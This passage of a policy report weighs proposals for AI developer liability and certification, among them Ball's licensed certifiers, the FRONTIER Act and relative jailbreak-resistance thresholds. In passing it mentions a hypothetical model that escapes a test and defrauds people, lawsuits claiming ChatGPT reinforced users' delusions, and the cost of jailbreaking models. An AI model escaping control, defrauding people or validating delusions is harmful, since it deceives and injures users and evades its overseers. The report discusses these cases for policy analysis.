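Ball proposes that developers could accept private supervision in exchange for protection from lawsuits over misuse. A legislature would create a commission to license several private certifiers. A developer could choose one, meet its technical standards and undergo a yearly audit. Victims could then not bring tort claims against the developer over its users' misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people.

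Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity, whose providers generally aren't liable for their customers' crimes. The comparison is weak for a model on the developer's own servers, because the model may write a fraudster's words, while a phone company only carries them. Ball also notes that many of the industries protected from liability are heavily regulated.

Victims would give up a great deal under this plan. Suppose a certifier accepted a single filter, and a developer negligently left out a second one that would have stopped an attack. Someone injured in that attack could recover nothing. Ball answers that a good certifier would demand the second filter before anyone was hurt. He also offers softer versions, in which the protection would cover only incidents below a limit, such as $500 million in damage, or certification would create a presumption of reasonable care that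 a victim could rebut. The presumption looks like the better compromise, because a victim could still win by showing that the certifier had missed an obvious weakness.

Certifiers may not test how well models resist attack, and may only review companies' paperwork. Ball lists protection against jailbreaks among the safeguards he wants to encourage, and he expects certifiers to develop automated tests, but he would leave the methods largely to them. One certifier might hire experts to attack a model for a month, while another might only confirm that the company had a testing policy. If a legislature wanted certificates to show that models resist attack, it could require certifiers to attack the models as a condition of their licenses.

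Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Ball would let the commission revoke the license of a negligent certifier, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. A developer would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because another client's failure could expose the developer to lawsuits.

This threat is less credible in an industry with few leading developers. If most of them used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose nearly the whole industry at once, so the commission might hesitate. The commission might also discover the problem only after a disaster, though it could act earlier by attacking a sample of certified models itself.

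### Who would set the test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also relies on licensed private verifiers. They would assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk.

This standard can be weaker than reasonable care. In the earlier hypothetical, a model with one filter causes $40 million of expected harm a year. If the model is worth $80 million a year to society, it passes the bill's test, which compares its total benefits with its total risk. Negligence law would still require the second filter, because the Hand formula considers each additional precaution separately.

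The bill is stronger on keeping tests up to date. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and explain how it would update them, and a Commerce Department official would have to approve the plan. The official would have to revoke a verifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete. The official would also have to revoke the license if models the verifier had approved failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

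The Center for AI Policy proposed a model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, under which independent auditors would certify that an AI system had sufficient safeguards. A new federal agency could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, so it could stop a release that an auditor had approved.

These proposals let verifiers or officials decide how many hours or dollars of attack safeguards must withstand. A number written into a statute would soon become outdated, but regulators could set a relative threshold. For example, they could require that breaking a model cost at least a tenth as much as breaking the best-protected model of similar ability. In FAR.AI's comparison, the best-protected models would have cost more than $14,000 to break, so the threshold would have been more than $1,400. Grok 4.5, which cost $58 to break, would have failed. The threshold would rise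 as the best safeguards improved, but it would be too low if every developer's safeguards were weak.

Ramakrishnan suggests another standard that would update itself. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that causes a catastrophe after leaving out a specific precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm. It could also make the developer's directors personally liable. This would make falling behind risky, but it could force companies to copy expensive precautions. If one developer added the $30 million layer from the earlier example, its rivals would feel pressure to add it too, even though it costs more than it saves.

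He doubts that any change to liability would be enough. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks rules that apply before release are urgently needed because highly dangerous abilities are emerging.

### What had reached a legislature by December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The same is true of the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles.

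In Illinois, OpenAI supported Senator Cunningham's bill to shield developers that publish safety documents, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Developers would not need a certificate, so the bill offered protection similar to Ball's with less supervision. It does not appear to have become law.

One part of the Future of Life Institute's bills is already law in California. Under Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, defendants cannot avoid liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. No state appears to have introduced either of the institute's bills in full. The institute published the strict liability bill in late July, after most state legislatures had finished their sessions for the year.

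The judge in the coordinated California cases against OpenAI could adopt Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine without a statute. It would help most in the suits whose claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions when no one had tried to defeat its safeguards.
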